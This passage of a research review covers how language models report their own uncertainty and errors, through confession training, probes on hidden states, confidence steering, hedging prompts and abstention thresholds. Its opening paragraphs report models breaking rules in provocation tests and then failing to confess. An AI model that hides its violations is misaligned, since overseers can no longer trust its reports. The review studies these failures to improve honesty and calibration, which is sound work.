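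In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, then admitted this in its confession. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke the rules and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher.

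Accounts differ on whether this works for hallucinations. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* cites the original study, by Joglekar and colleagues, as showing that the ability "fails to transfer to hallucinations", and argues that a model can't report errors it doesn't represent internally. OpenAI lists hallucination among the behaviours it tested and says the model is very likely to confess to them.

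They agree more closely on the cause of the failures. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from unclear instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. A follow-up by Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, also reports that confessions fail more often after genuine confusion than after intentional misbehaviour. In their tests, further training made the model more likely to admit a violation outright, though results varied between tests.

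This suggests that a model may be able to confess to a guess that varies between samples, but not to an error it repeats every time. The judge can't easily correct such an error either, because confession training works without an answer key. Rewarding honesty can then lead the model to say sincerely, but wrongly, that its answer was fine.

### The model's own signal or the type of question?

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains the standard test for whether a model draws on its internal state when it predicts its own behaviour. Researchers train one model to predict itself and use the same data to train a second model to predict the first. If the first model can draw on its internal state, it should make better predictions than the second. The paper found no such advantage when models predicted how their answers would change with the prompt. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025)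 likewise found no consistent advantage when models predicted whether their own answers were right.

A model's own hidden states may predict whether it will answer correctly slightly better than another model's do, but this advantage may be hidden because models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. The three models they compared, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions. Over all questions, another model's hidden states usually worked about as well as the model's own. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own hidden states worked better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%, but in maths they gave no advantage.

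Much of what predicts an error is therefore a property of the question that another model can also detect, so training can easily improve test scores by teaching a model which questions are hard. The main experiments on TruthRL, the calibration reward, RLMF and answer specificity don't test for this. Researchers could do so by training two copies of a model, one on labels from its own mistakes and the other on labels from a different model's. If both copies abstained equally well on questions where the two models' results differ, the training would have taught them about the questions.

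In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question and, in a separate prompt, whether it knows the answer. The model earns a point for a right answer and a point for correctly saying "yes" or "no" about knowing it. The researchers make many copies of the model with small random changes to its weights, then move the weights towards the copies that earn the most points. After this training on trivia, the AUROC of three Qwen2.5 models was about 0.75. The training also helped with a prompt that simply allowed "I don't know". The 3-billion-parameter model's choice to answer or decline matched its knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%.

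Park and colleagues then taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model half of a set of question-and-answer pairs about fictional events before giving it the same trivia training. It couldn't have met these events in pretraining, so general familiarity was no help. They measured

d′ = z(share of "yes" when the answer is right) − z(share of "yes" when it is wrong)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A score of 0 means that "yes" carries no information. The trivia training raised d′ on the fictional questions from 0.20 to 0.65, and Park and colleagues conclude that the model consults its internal state.

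Their other figures weaken that conclusion. The trained model got 51.1% of the fictional questions right, so saying "no" every time would have matched its knowledge 48.9% of the time. Its replies matched 49.0% of the time, down from 53.9% before the trivia training. With a positive d′, a rate that low is possible only if the model almost never said "yes", so the score of 0.65 probably depends on very few replies. The model might also have recognized the wording of questions it had been trained on without recalling the answers. Teaching the facts in one wording and asking about them in another would help rule that out.

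Steering the trained model along a direction that tracks its intrinsic confidence would directly test whether training made abstention depend on that confidence. If it did, steering should have a larger effect on whether the model abstains than it had before training, but the effect should be no larger if training only taught the model to doubt certain kinds of question.

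## Can the signal be put to use without retraining the model?

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it. They can change the prompt, and if they have the weights, they can also change the hidden states while the model runs. Or they can leave both alone and use a separate rule to choose which of the model's answers to show.

### Asking for faithful wording

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether prompts can make a model's wording match its intrinsic confidence. They scored 16 models on ten datasets with cMFG, the measure on which a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models averaged 0.36 to 0.54. Four plain instructions to do so worked about equally well. With the best prompt for each model and dataset, the averages rose only to between 0.50 and 0.62.

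In their own method, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a system prompt that tells the model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. On PopQA, these prompts raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 with a plain instruction to 0.75, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73. Accuracy changed little. The largest relative gain was 61%, and human judges preferred the new replies to those from the plain instruction 83% of the time.

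The higher scores don't show that the hedges are in the right places, since expressing the same moderate confidence every time would also score 0.75. Prompts that kept the examples of hedges but dropped the talk of self-awareness still produced roughly half to three quarters of the gain.

The prompts also seem to do little for models that reason at length. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found that with the most effective kind of *MetaFaith* prompt, accuracy rose but faithfulness changed by about zero on average. They scored the reasoning steps, not the final reply, so the prompt may still have improved what users read.

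The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisive wording correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence based on repeated sampling. Token probabilities partly reflect the wording itself, which may explain some of the difference.

### Two directions in the hidden state

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined the internal workings of language models to find out why their stated confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on maths problems from the MATH dataset, trivia, exam questions and questions that invite common misconceptions.

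A model answered each question 50 times, and the share of correct answers served as its true chance of success. One linear probe predicted this share from the hidden state at the end of the question. Another predicted the confidence the model stated when prompted to rate its chances without solving the problem. In Qwen, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

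Each probe reads the hidden state along one direction, and the two directions were nearly orthogonal, which means at right angles. North and east are orthogonal on a map, so someone who walks due east gets no further north. In the same way, if w is the accuracy probe's direction and someone adds a multiple of another vector v to the hidden state h, the probe's reading becomes

(h + αv)·w = h·w + α(v·w)

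When v and w are orthogonal, v·w is zero and the reading doesn't change. Qwen's two directions were nearly orthogonal. The cosine between them stayed below 0.04, an angle of about 88 degrees. The stated confidence could therefore be pushed up to 95% while the internal estimate stayed at 40%.

Orthogonality alone is weak evidence of a separation, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Readings along orthogonal directions can also be correlated, just as height and weight are separate axes on a chart but taller people tend to be heavier. Miao and Ungar therefore compared whole groups of directions, and the strongest correlation between the groups was 0.40. Removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy left the stated-confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. Removing the ten that best predicted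 stated confidence left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%, so the two overlap slightly.

The angle also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar built each direction by subtracting one average hidden state from another, the cosine was as high as +0.26 if the model only had to rate its confidence, but as low as −0.63 if the prompt also told it to solve the problem. In the negative case, higher stated confidence went with lower accuracy. They call this "reasoning contamination". But that prompt told the model to rate its confidence before solving the problem, and the hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction to solve the problem must have been enough to change the relationship.

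### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar built a steering vector to change a model's stated confidence. They asked the model for its confidence on the same question with 11 different prompts, then subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ones. Most of the prompts urged caution or boldness, so the vector may partly represent having been told to be cautious. On maths problems, it could move Llama's average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. A vector built from maths problems also worked on the other datasets, though only weakly in Qwen.

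Their method first uses the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of getting the question right, then looks up how strongly to steer the model so that it states that number as its confidence. Suppose the probe gives Llama a 40% chance on a maths problem. On maths problems, a steering strength of −0.25 produced an average stated confidence of 37% and no steering produced 45%, so the method would choose about −0.17. The model states its confidence with this steering and solves the problem in a separate run without it.

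| Model | Calibration error before | After steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points | 3.4 times |

The paper describes the improvement as four- to sevenfold, although its figures give a wider range. These figures come only from the MATH benchmark, and each stated confidence is an average over 50 replies, so the confidence stated in a single reply would be less reliable.

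The paper also lacks some simple comparisons. Its token probabilities were off by 68 to 75 points, which implies that the models solved at most about a third of the problems. Always stating a low confidence might therefore have done fairly well. It is also easy to get low calibration error without using the hidden states. When Kumaran and colleagues rescaled their models' stated confidence using questions with known answers, its calibration error fell from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. Rescaling keeps the answers ranked by confidence in the same order, so it can't make the confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

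Developers could also show the probe's estimate to the user instead of steering the model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe's estimates with a forecasting model's stated probabilities. The probe had about half the calibration error (0.044 against 0.093) and stayed better calibrated on questions from two new sources. But the two were equally good at discrimination, with AUROCs of about 0.76.

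Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, did improve discrimination. Qwen3-4B answered maths problems and then stated whether it was confident, writing "yes" 97.5% of the time. The researchers trained a probe to detect when "yes" followed a wrong answer. When the probe's estimated probability of this was at least 50%, their method changed the strength of some attention heads in later layers. This turned 82.2% of the unjustified "yes" replies into "no", along with 10.8% of the justified ones, and raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.90. In Gemma3-4B, it changed 52.5% of the unjustified replies and 11.6% of the justified ones. Ordinary steering at the probe's layer corrected at most 0.5% of the unjustified replies in either model, so steering that works in one experiment may not work in another.

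### Withholding answers from outside

An outside rule withholds the model's low-confidence answers and leaves the rest unchanged. The enforced scoring rule in RiskEval and the policy that read the commit-abstain circuit both worked this way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a simple confidence threshold with training a model to abstain in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*.

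For a fair comparison, the researchers had both methods answer the same share of questions. They then separated two ways of reducing errors:

wrong answers left = wrong answers at the start − net corrections − wrong answers withheld

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 32 of those answers and 8 right ones. That leaves 8 errors in 60 answers, or 13%. If training makes the model decline the same 40 questions but also corrects 3 of the remaining answers, 5 errors are left, or 8%. The trained model has the lower error rate even though it is no better at choosing what to decline.

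This is close to what Zhang and colleagues found in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Of the questions that models trained with TruthRL declined, the original models had got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% for questions declined using a threshold on semantic entropy, but only 59.5% using a threshold on token probability. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose training a model only for accuracy and using a threshold to decide when it abstains. This still involves retraining, but they also tested thresholds on the original models. The table gives the average share of answers that were wrong. Within each row, every method answered the same share of questions.

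| Compared with | Trained to abstain | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | Trained for accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO, a newer reinforcement learning method | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, no reward for abstaining | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

Without retraining, a threshold beat two of the three methods but lost to TruthRL by more than 4 points. The threshold is also easier to adjust than TruthRL. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstention changed its answer rate by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. Wei and colleagues found a larger effect, but they tested a model that could consult documents.

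However, a strict threshold can't make a weak model reliable. When Qwen2.5-7B answered only the fifth of PopQA questions on which it was most certain, as measured by semantic entropy, a third of its answers were still wrong.

### When can a threshold guarantee an error rate?

Zhang and colleagues offer no guarantee about errors on new questions. Getting one requires held-out questions with known answers. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) count the errors that a threshold would let through on such questions. They calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, allowing for chance in the sample, and accept the threshold only if this limit is below the target.

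Suppose the target is 10% and the developer wants 95% confidence. If the threshold lets through n answers and all are right, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This falls below 10% only when n is at least 29, so a perfect record on 20 questions isn't enough. With 100 answers, the threshold passes if 4 are wrong but fails if 5 are, even though a 5% error rate is half the target.

When a developer tests many thresholds, one may pass by luck. The developer can guard against this by testing them in order from strictest to most permissive and stopping at the first failure. Salem and colleagues instead take the most permissive threshold that passes, which weakens their guarantee.

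The error rate among the answers given is also hard to bound, because a stricter threshold may remove more right answers than wrong ones and raise the rate. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the standard theorem of conformal risk control, a general method for setting such thresholds, therefore doesn't directly apply. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses the method to bound a more lenient measure, wrong answers as a share of all questions. That bound holds only on average across questions.

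All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means the new questions must be so similar to the held-out ones that the order of the combined set carries no information. A hospital that sets its threshold on common illnesses loses the guarantee when patients start asking about rare ones. In experiments by Salem and colleagues, a moderate change in the mix of questions pushed the error rate for some group of questions over the target in up to 47% of trials.

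Their remedy is to set separate thresholds by topic and difficulty. On a set of school science questions, this kept Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B within the target in all 500 trials, but the models answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions. On a harder exam, the method either made the models decline every question or left Llama slightly over the target.

A rule that declines every question meets any error target, so Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, also require that a minimum share of questions be answered. They prove that if a developer knows only a limit on how much more common any kind of question could have become, no amount of data is always enough to guarantee both the error target and the minimum share. A guarantee is possible with stronger assumptions about how the questions changed, but their method gave none when they moved from questions about Wikipedia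 passages to questions about news articles.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Access needed | Cost | New topics | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MetaFaith* prompt | Text only | A longer prompt | Worked on ten datasets, but not in reasoning models | Almost none |
| Changing hidden states | Weights | Labelled questions and, for Miao and Ungar's method, a separate run to state confidence | Full methods tested only on maths | None withheld, but some right answers marked as doubtful |
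| Outside threshold | Text, probabilities or weights, depending on the signal | Labelled questions to set the threshold, plus about ten extra answers per question for semantic entropy | Guarantee lapses when the questions change | Every right answer below the threshold |

Prompting takes the least compute for someone who can see only a model's text, but it comes with no guarantee about errors. Withholding answers when semantic entropy exceeds a threshold also requires only the text, and is better where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Someone with access to the weights can replace the repeated sampling that semantic entropy requires with a probe, which takes almost no compute per question. Steering is harder to justify, because the user could read the probe's estimate directly.

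When a model has been trained to abstain, adding an outside threshold can withhold more of its answers but can't recover those the model has already declined to give.

### Is the corrected model governed by its own uncertainty?

Prompting is the only one of these methods in which nothing outside the model reads the signal. If the model's hedges follow its confidence after a prompt, the model must have connected the two itself. The *MetaFaith* prompts of Liu and colleagues may get models to do this, but the higher scores they produce don't prove it.

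With steering, the signal comes from the model's hidden states, but the researchers decide what number the model states. They fitted the probe to known answers and chose how strongly to steer. The same vector would make the model state 90% on a question where the probe's estimate was 20%.

A threshold outside the model makes the system's decision to show an answer depend on the signal by design. It doesn't change what the model writes, since the model would produce the same answer whether or not the rule withheld it. One could object that this distinction between system and model is arbitrary, because a developer could build the probe and the threshold into the network as an extra layer. The calculation would then happen inside the model, and a user who only wants fewer wrong answers would notice no difference.

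An outside rule that sees only a finished reply can withhold or flag it. If uncertainty affected the writing itself, the model could leave out one doubtful date or look it up before going on. An outside rule can also go out of date when the model changes. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training for accuracy made several confidence measures much worse at separating Llama's right answers from its wrong ones. The probe held up better, probably because the researchers refitted it to the new model.
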